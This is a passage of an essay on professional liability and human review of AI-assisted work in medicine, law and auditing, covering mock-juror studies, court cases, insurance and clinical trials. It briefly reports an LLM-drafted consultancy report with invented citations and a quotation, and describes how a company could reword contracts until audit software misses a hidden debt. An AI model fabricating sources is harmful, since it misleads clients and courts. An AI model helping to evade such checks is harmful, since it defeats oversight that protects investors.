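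A professional breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably careful member of the profession would have done. Common practice is good evidence of that standard but doesn't settle it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges that sank in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the forecast, even though carrying a radio was not yet the general custom. By the same reasoning, a court could one day find a hospital negligent for not using a good AI tool. A doctor can therefore get into trouble for ignoring an AI tool's correct advice as well as for following its mistakes.

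To prove causation, a patient generally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. When the British breast screening readers worked without AI, they found a median of 71% of the cancers the tool had missed. A patient could use a figure like that to argue that a careful reader would probably have found theirs. If unaided readers found only 40% of such cancers, the claim would probably fail even if the radiologist had barely looked at the scan, so negligence law does little to punish a cursory review of a hard case.

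Losses from AI errors can vary widely. An invented quotation in a report may harm nobody, but a tool that misreads the same lease clause for fifty clients could lead to fifty claims at once.

### What mock jurors blame doctors for

Some legal scholars expected the law to make doctors wary of AI. Doctors who give the usual treatment are fairly safe from lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the argument that they should therefore use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. Doctors who did this would get no benefit when the AI's recommendation was better than their own plan.

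*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary people would judge doctors who use AI advice. In the study, 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the usual dose or one five times higher, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

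Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts often leave the decision to a jury.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
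| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, doctors who gave the usual dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't, a gap of 1.22 points. The gap was the same for the unusual dose. Giving the usual dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68 points. Agreeing with the AI therefore protected doctors more than giving standard treatment did, even though the advice they had accepted turned out to be wrong for the patient.

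By 2023, agreement added only 0.42 points among American adults, about a third as much as before. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The later result suggests the opposite, though the wording of the question differed somewhat between the two studies. Among the German physicians, agreement added about 0.5, and the dose made no significant difference.

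These ratings apply only once a patient has come to harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's total risk also depends on how likely the harm is:

risk of liability = P(harm) × P(blame, given harm)

Suppose that accepting the AI's advice would harm 10% of patients and that jurors would blame the doctor in 30% of those cases. The doctor's risk of being blamed is then 3%. If rejecting the advice would harm only 4% of patients, that risk falls to 2%, even if jurors would blame the doctor in half of those cases. Doctors who are confident that the AI is wrong therefore still have a legal reason to overrule it, because a healthy patient has nothing to sue about. Doctors who are unsure whether it is wrong have a reason to follow it.

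Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people whether a radiologist had met the duty of care in two made-up lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

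| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who thinks an AI flag is a false alarm can dismiss it or order another scan. Dismissing it spares the patient a scan but looks bad in court if the flag was right, while ordering the scan is little burden to the radiologist. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

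Jurors give radiologists a strong reason to act on the AI's warnings but little extra reason to search where it has marked nothing. Radiologists who missed what the AI had also missed fared no worse with jurors than those who had no AI. In the brain bleed case, they did much better if jurors heard how rarely the tool's all-clears are wrong. The British readers overlooked cancers in unmarked areas even though they had found them on their own.

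Penn State's follow-up study, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, had a more encouraging result. Its 282 participants judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag. This rewards radiologists for forming their own opinion first, which should keep their errors more independent of the AI's. But participants knew only that there had been two readings, and a hurried radiologist could record two quick glances.

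The error rates could also give hospitals a legal reason to test their AI tools, because a hospital that knows half of its tool's flags are false alarms can tell that to a jury.

Unlike jurors in a real trial, the participants in these studies read a short summary alone, without hearing opposing experts or arguing with other jurors. The AI was also right in every version where the doctor overruled it, so some of the blame may have come from hindsight.

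### The few decided cases

Experts told Bettelheim that there are still few precedents on AI and malpractice. No court seems to have decided after a full trial whether a doctor or an auditor was negligent to rely on a modern AI tool. Such cases take years, and most malpractice claims settle out of public view. People have also sued AI companies directly. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes one such suit, but its claims are still unproven, and they concern a chatbot's advice rather than a professional's check.

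The closest ruling is the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, which concerns older software that compares test results with fixed protocols. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a heart clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic's staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled his heart ultrasound normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner then told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors said nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died.

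The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. HeartWise's licence left final decisions about patient care to the clinic, so interpreting the tests was the doctors' job. The court also had other reasons, which news coverage tends to leave out. Sampson's widow had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or that its protocols were inaccurate. Her own cardiologist said the program suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29.

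The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over how it had described the program, so the ruling doesn't show that a licence protects a vendor from every claim. A patient who alleged that the software itself was faulty, and had an expert to support this, might do better. The court revived negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors as well, but on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the doctors had been careless.

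### What contracts leave to the user

General-purpose AI tools come with similar terms. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals required users to check the accuracy of output before relying on it, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous year. An accountant who paid $20 a month and passed on a mistake that cost a client $1 million could recover at most $240 from OpenAI under those terms. Unlike large firms, small practices usually can't negotiate better terms.

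A cap like this binds the customer who accepted it, so an injured patient may still be able to sue the developer. A European Union directive due to apply from 9 December 2026 will make that easier. It treats software as a product, so people can claim for injuries from defective AI without proving negligence. The directive covers physical harm and damaged property but not purely financial loss, so it will help patients far more than investors.

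A professional's contract can also give the client a remedy. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report to the government on a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Chris Rudge, a university researcher, had noticed that the report cited academic works that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an LLM.

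A refund is simpler than a negligence claim because the government doesn't have to prove that a false citation caused it to lose money. It is also a mild penalty, and probably hurt Deloitte less than the publicity did. The firm kept most of its fee, and would have kept all of it if nobody outside the firm had checked the references.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the commentary blamed the pilots, although years of automation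 had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

An auditor could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the firm chooses the AI tool, allows an hour for reviewing 400 leases and has the auditor approve the result. At ten minutes per lease, the auditor could check about six, but would be blamed for an error in any of the 400. There is some evidence that people assign blame this way. Johns Hopkins researchers whom Bettelheim quotes found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because people assume that the human controls the technology.

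*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) asked for laws to protect physicians when an AI tool they used as intended harms a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals and insurers to be responsible for tools they force doctors to use. Earlier in the year, it had insisted that AI remain under physicians' oversight. It is awkward to ask for both the final say and protection from its consequences, but the AMA has a good point about cases in which a tool bases its advice on incomplete or outdated records that the doctor has no way to see.

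The case against such a shield is that a named person who must answer for an error has the best reason to look for it. Doctors who can't lose a lawsuit over an AI's advice have one less reason to question it. Shared responsibility can mean that nobody checks, as the New York loose-brick case suggests, and the vendor can't examine the patient or read the client's lease.

I think who pays should depend on who could have prevented the particular error at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out this test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

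A lawyer should pay for an invented citation, because looking one up takes a minute. When a triage tool uses last year's blood test, the doctor can't tell, so the hospital or the vendor should pay for that error. In the lease example, the firm should pay because it set the time limit.

Employers are generally legally liable for their employees' negligence. A hospital, an audit firm or an insurer will often pay the damages, while the individual bears the harm to their reputation and any professional discipline.

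### What insurers ask, exclude and charge

Insurers pay most successful claims, so their terms affect how strongly professionals feel the threat of liability. Insurers of American lawyers have started to see AI claims. In a survey by the insurance broker EPIC, seven of 13 insurers reported an increase in these claims over the past year (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). The 13 cover more than 80% of the 200 law firms on a leading industry list (Bolivar, *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*). In earlier surveys, insurers had asked firms about AI but had not seen any claims.

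An insurer that went from no claims to one would count as reporting an increase, so the result is weak evidence of how many claims there are. Snape also cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI for work rose from 31% to 69% in a year. Claims could double because of that growth alone, without anyone becoming more careless.

Insurance prices don't seem to reflect the risk yet. Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends* describes American lawyers' liability rates as largely flat. The Law Gazette reports that insurers in Britain are competing for law firms' business, though brokers advise firms to keep up supervision as they adopt AI. An insurer could reward checking by charging less to firms that measure how often their reviewers catch errors. Asking whether a firm has an AI policy is easier but less informative, since the Oregon lawyer with the fake citations had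 one.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *Most carriers are silent on AI* that most insurers' policies don't mention AI. Under such a policy, an AI-assisted mistake may well count as an ordinary professional error. But Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading in both general and professional liability policies. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force. That article is about contractors, so the number doesn't show how many doctors or lawyers have lost cover.

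If insurers excluded AI mistakes from cover, professionals would have a much stronger reason to check the AI's work, since they would pay for mistakes themselves. They would also have a reason to hide their use of AI, and a client with a valid claim could find that the professional can't pay it. English solicitors have to buy insurance whose minimum terms limit what insurers can exclude, partly to protect clients from unpaid claims.

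### Whether the threat is strong enough

Individual professionals rarely face a claim over any one piece of work. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* describes research finding that an average radiologist can expect at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 studies, or about every seven years. Spending one extra minute on each of those studies would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work. A radiologist thinking only about lawsuits might not think avoiding one claim is worth that much time, especially since the extra minute wouldn't prevent every mistake.

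Many claims also fail. LAWPRO (2026), which insures lawyers in Ontario, paid claimants nothing in about 89% of the claims it closed. That figure covers claims of all kinds, including some without merit, so it doesn't measure how often careless lawyers escape liability. Even when a claim fails, the professional may spend years worrying and dealing with defence lawyers, and insurance doesn't make up for that.

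The fifth premise is therefore partly right. Liability gives doctors a reason to take AI warnings seriously and to record that they looked at a scan themselves, but only a weak reason to search for what the AI missed. Liability should work better against errors that a client can easily trace to the professional, such as an invented case in a brief.

Audit firms face more uneven liability. Investors often can't sue them for negligence, and many misstatements never surface. But when a large company collapses, its liquidators can sue for enormous sums. In 2023, KPMG settled a £1.3 billion claim over its audits of Carillion, a British construction company that had failed five years earlier. A firm that fears such a claim has good reason to test its AI tools on the audits most likely to lead to one, but much less reason to worry about a tool that makes small mistakes in every audit.

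## Whether a professional's review still improves the AI's answer

Jurors and regulators hold professionals responsible for AI-assisted work, which makes sense if a professional's review improves the work. The main rival to the pessimistic argument is that it doesn't. If an AI tool is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer may introduce more errors than they correct, and the public would be safer without the review.

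### When a review does harm

A reviewer can correct the AI's errors but can also make false overrides. With e as the AI's error rate and c as the reviewer's catch rate, as before, let f be the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review improves accuracy only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

Suppose an AI tool gets 2% of 1,000 answers wrong and a reviewer corrects 30% of those 20 errors, or 6 answers. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 6 of the 980 correct answers, just over 0.6% of them, the review doesn't increase the number of correct answers.

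The same condition can be written as c/f > (1 − e)/e, meaning a reviewer must be more than (1 − e)/e times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The figures below are illustrative and assume a catch rate of 30%.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 answers | False-override rate that cancels the gain | How many times likelier a correction must be |
|---|---|---|---|
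| 33% | 99 | 14.8% | 2 |
| 10% | 30 | 3.3% | 9 |
| 2% | 6 | 0.6% | 49 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 0.15% | 199 |

A reviewer who accepts every AI answer catches no errors and overrules no correct answers, so the review has no effect on the answers. Reviewers make the answers worse when they overrule the AI without being able to tell when it is wrong.

A professional's review can help even when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. A doctor who would be right 55% of the time alone can still improve the answers of an AI that is right 67% of the time, provided the doctor recognises some of its mistakes.

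The condition also counts all errors as equally bad. If missing a cancer is ten times worse than ordering a needless scan, a radiologist who orders five needless scans for every extra cancer found still does more good than harm. The condition also leaves out the reviewer's time, which might help more patients elsewhere.

Researchers can compare the accuracy of the AI's answers before and after review on the same cases, without measuring c and f separately. Surprisingly few trials make this comparison.

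### Breast screening

The best evidence from real patients comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this double reading or a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

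Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. It also cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

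That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and they succeeded. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues also report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, whether or not AI was used.

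For most women, AI replaced one of two human readers, and the results were at least as good. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial can't show how AI would have done alone. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI's results are compatible with the British study in which readers missed cancers that the AI had missed. The British study deliberately included many such cases, which are much rarer in ordinary screening. The Swedish radiologists may also have missed cancers that the AI missed and still found more overall because the AI drew their attention to others.

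### Diagnosis

People who doubt that a professional's review still improves the AI's answer most often cite a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, who gave 50 physicians six written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians could question the chatbot as they liked rather than review a finished answer, and what a chatbot writes depends on what people ask it. Many of them may never have seen an answer as good as the ones that scored 92%, so the 16-point gap does not necessarily mean that they rejected better answers.

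In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues set up a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on where the two differed. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first, and 43 gave their own answers before seeing it.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
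| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The study's abstract gives 90% for AI alone, apparently because it uses the median. By either figure, the clinicians' scores with AI were not significantly different from the AI's own. The wide gap in the earlier trial was therefore probably due in large part to how the physicians used the chatbot. But the new trial provides no evidence that the clinicians improved on the AI's answers, though it was too small to detect a modest effect.

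Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The AI's second opinion was less independent than it was meant to be. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the clinician's answer first, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor can get a more independent second opinion by asking for the AI's answer before sharing their own.

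Both trials used invented or edited case descriptions. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, OpenAI's o1 model named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two experienced physicians. The physicians who graded the answers could rarely tell which came from the AI.

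By the time of admission to a ward, the AI scored 81.6% and the better physician 78.9%, so the AI's advantage was largest earlier, when little information was available. The AI and the physicians worked from text alone, without seeing how ill or distressed the patient looked. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency decisions are often more about who needs treatment first than about diagnosis.

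No doctor reviewed the AI's answers in this study, so it can't show whether review would have helped. But o1 got about a third of the triage cases wrong. At that error rate, a reviewer needs to be only about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to improve accuracy overall. Today's models are considerably stronger than o1, so a reviewer would need a higher ratio to improve their answers.

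### When the AI reviews the clinician

The professional can also do the work first and have the AI check it for errors. This keeps the professional in practice and lets them form an opinion before the AI can influence it.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has tested this arrangement on a large scale. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship, provide most of its care. As they type their notes, an LLM checks them in the background. A green mark means it found no problem, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one is a warning that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still decides what to do.

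Penda had learned from an earlier version of the tool, which clinicians had to open themselves. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). The paper's study of the newer version covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those without it.

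Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model. The physicians also judged the notes, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes could improve the notes more than the care. When GPT-4.1 did the grading, the measured fall in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% when the physicians did it. That is a good reason to be wary of letting one AI grade work that another AI helped with.

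A randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as coming back with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

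The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. As in the earlier study, clinicians with AI wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions were unjustified 72% of the time.

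This is probably the best evidence that professionals fail to use good AI advice in real work. It also shows why having the AI check the professional doesn't solve everything, since a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Following every warning would have caused some harm too, because the panel considered the advice in about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate.

### Legal work

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare people alone, AI alone and both together. It looks at debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person being sued never responded, so the court can order them to pay without a trial. Only the court's staff check the debt collector's papers, and they spend about four minutes on a file that averages 55 pages. The researchers found that 4% of 188 cases in which the court had ordered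 payment had defects that should have prevented the order.

They then trained 66 law students to check such files against seven legal requirements, such as whether the debt was too old to claim. Half the test conditions included an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it. On average across the seven requirements, students were right 88.4% of the time without the AI and 93.7% with it, while the AI alone was right 92.7% of the time. The students were also about a quarter faster with the AI.

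The students improved on the AI's accuracy for six of the seven requirements, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes even though the AI was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. The quotations probably helped, since checking a payment date against a quoted sentence takes seconds.

But the students had up to ten minutes per case and reviewed no more than 12 cases each. Court staff with thousands of files might soon start accepting the recommendations without reading the quotations.

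Other legal trials are less informative about review. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students one of two AI tools or none. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on the tasks with significant gains. But the researchers didn't grade the AI's work on its own, so the results don't show whether the students improved its drafts or made them worse.

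Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 law students used AI to revise memos they had written without it. Weak memos often got better, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The AI may have wrongly overridden good analysis, replacing it with something more ordinary. Regression to the mean could also explain part of this pattern.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

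In August 2026 the American medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone is likely to become better than doctors, including doctors who use AI, at five tasks: taking a patient's history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect that by 2030 AI will be ready to do some of this work without a doctor.

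Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Khoslas stand to gain if regulators stop requiring a doctor's approval, so their evidence deserves a careful look.

The main evidence about review for the rival view is a 2024 analysis that combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made them worse on average when the AI was better. This supports that view more directly than any single trial does, but an average over varied tasks can't show what will happen in a particular one. For example, the law students who checked debt cases showed no sign of making a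 better AI worse.

Emanuel and his co-authors blame algorithm aversion and deskilling, though the evidence for deskilling is still weak. They say that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among experts. But experiments have also found that doctors accept wrong advice too readily. A reviewer who trusts the AI too much won't correct its errors, while one who trusts it too little may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

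Some of their evidence that AI beats doctors is also weaker than it sounds. In one study they cite, Microsoft's system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 hard cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the people citing this study dismissed an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but the trial with the 92% score also used an old model.

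The evidence that AI can work without a professional's review is stronger for narrow tasks. In a 2023 trial, a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin for patients with diabetes got them to the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

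In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. Many wouldn't, and that matters, but their preference doesn't show that a doctor's review makes the treatment safer. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said they should keep the final say, though they also have an interest in the answer.

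The physician Sumant Ranji makes a better objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He argues that most of the evidence concerns steps in care, such as naming a diagnosis, and that doing better on these doesn't always make patients healthier. In the Kenyan trial he cites, the notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. His objection seems right, but it applies to both sides, since there is also little evidence that a doctor's review of AI answers makes patients healthier.

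Some critics of AI in medicine are just as doubtful about review. In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a doctor who thinks a patient's thyroid lump is harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy, while overruling it means extra paperwork and a risk of being sued if the tool was right. They argue that relying on doctors to catch such errors shifts responsibility for safety from the developers to people who can't reliably provide it.

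The JAMA and BMJ articles agree that the doctor is a poor safeguard. Emanuel and his co-authors conclude that the doctor should eventually step aside. But if doctors can't reliably catch a tool's errors, it is equally reasonable to conclude that nobody should use the tool until someone has shown it is safe without a doctor's review.

### What average accuracy leaves out

An AI tool that is right 98% of the time may be right far less often for some patients. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients are ordinary cases, for which the tool is wrong 1% of the time, and 50 are unusual, for which it is wrong 21% of the time. Its overall error rate is still 2%. If a doctor catches 30% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of right answers, reviewing everyone corrects 6 answers and spoils about 10. Reviewing only the unusual patients corrects about 3 and spoils fewer than 1.

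Review can therefore do harm on average and still be worth keeping for unusual cases. Similarly, in the MASAI trial, only the highest-risk mammograms went to a second radiologist. Selective review works only if someone can identify the unusual cases in advance, and a tool that misses a rare disease may also fail to flag the patient as unusual. In another part of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

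The AI may reason well but get the answer wrong because the record is incomplete. A patient may mention only in person that they have stopped taking their tablets. A lease may look ordinary until the auditor hears about a side agreement that nobody put in the file. A professional can help here even if they are worse than the AI at analysing what is written down, but only if they talk to the patient or client rather than just review the same file.

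Accuracy tests also usually assume that nobody is trying to fool the tool. A company that wants to hide a debt could buy the software its auditor uses and reword its contracts until the software misses it. The tool might keep its 98% average on honest contracts and fail on nearly all of the dishonest ones, the ones investors most need it to catch. Human auditors can be fooled too, but a company can't privately test different wordings on them beforehand.

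One flawed tool can repeat the same error in thousands of cases. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model when outside researchers tested it, and it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If a thousand doctors each see one patient whom such a tool has misjudged, each may think the error was bad luck.

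### Withdrawing review in stages

Regulators could also reduce doctors' review gradually. For example, a regulator could let an AI tool prescribe skin creams on the condition that doctors approve every prescription for the first 200 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 800, and then check only a monthly sample.

Reducing review in stages would be more sensible than keeping full review forever or dropping it at once, because doctors can learn in the early stages how often the AI is wrong. But if they find no errors among 200 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and if they find none among 1,000, it could be as high as about 0.3%. A mistake that affects one patient in 5,000 has only about a one-in-five chance of appearing among the first 1,000. These figures assume that the doctors notice every error, which is optimistic for someone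 who has just approved 90 good prescriptions in a row.

One thousand patients may be enough for skin creams, since most mistakes would be mild and patients would notice them, but far too few for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

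## Who can check the AI that professionals rely on

A doctor who approves an AI tool's first 200 prescriptions is checking the tool, and patients depend on how well the doctor checks. A hospital could have a colleague reread a sample of those prescriptions, but the colleague might be careless too. The last premise of the pessimistic argument, that no outside check catches the errors that remain, is weakest in court, where an opponent can look for them. Most audits, diagnoses and contracts have no opponent to do this.

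### Why every checker needs a checker

Suppose an AI tool fills in the table of 400 leases and an auditor approves it. A quality reviewer at the firm approves the auditor's file, and a regulator approves the firm's quality reviews. Each checker is there because the one below might have missed something, but each new checker might miss something too. Philosophers call this a regress, a chain in which every step needs another like it.

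Extra layers of review help only if the people in them check the work itself. If the auditor, the reviewer and the regulator each catch half the errors that reach them, one error in eight gets past all three. If the reviewer and the regulator only confirm that the person below them signed, half the errors get through, the same as with the auditor alone.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes the problem for AI agents that supervise other agents. Everyone who receives an approval has to take it on trust, but anyone with access can test the reason for it. For example, if an auditor's table says only that a lease is "renewable until 2035", a regulator has nothing to test. If the entry adds "clause 14, page 32", the regulator can check the lease without needing to know whether the auditor was careful.

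In practice, the chain of checkers ends with checks that don't require trusting the checker. The simplest is looking up a citation. Another is measuring outcomes, such as how many patients reached the right insulin dose. A third is testing the tool or its reviewer on cases with settled answers and counting the mistakes.

None of these checks works perfectly. A citation helps only if someone follows it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people opened at least one of an AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. People still relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources, perhaps because the links looked credible. Outcomes can take a long time to appear, and most corporate frauds may never come to light.

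Tests with known answers need a reliable answer key. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by the share of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells, and an answer key based on majority vote hides that disagreement. A tool that scores 94% on such a test agrees with one group of experts 94% of the time, but it may be right more or less often than that. An answer key for lease end dates is easier to make, because the date is usually written in the lease.

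### What each possible checker can see and do

A useful checker must be able to see the errors, have a reason to look for them and be able to act on them. Each of the obvious candidates lacks at least one of these.

| Checker | What they see | Incentive | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professional's own firm | The evidence, the AI's output and the reviewer's corrections | Saves money on quick reviews, but may pay for mistakes | Can change the tool, the workload or the reviewer at once |
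| The vendor | The model, and errors that customers report | Wants sales, and contracts limit what it pays | Can fix the tool for every customer |
| Independent AI auditors | Whatever the vendor or firm shows them | Usually paid by the organisation they test | Can refuse a certificate, if anyone requires one |
| Professional regulators | Firms' procedures and a sample of finished work | A public duty, with limited staff | Can fine firms or remove licences, but rarely reach vendors |
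| Authorities enforcing general AI law | Technical documents and records for the tools the law covers | A public duty, with limited staff | Can fine vendors and restrict their tools |

The firm has the most information for checking the AI, because only it can compare the AI's table with the leases, find out how long the auditor spent on the table and count what the auditor changed. But a firm that bought the tool to save time has little incentive to find out that its staff need more time. When the FRC reviewed the largest British audit firms, they did not formally measure their tools' effect on quality. Insurers could push firms to do so.

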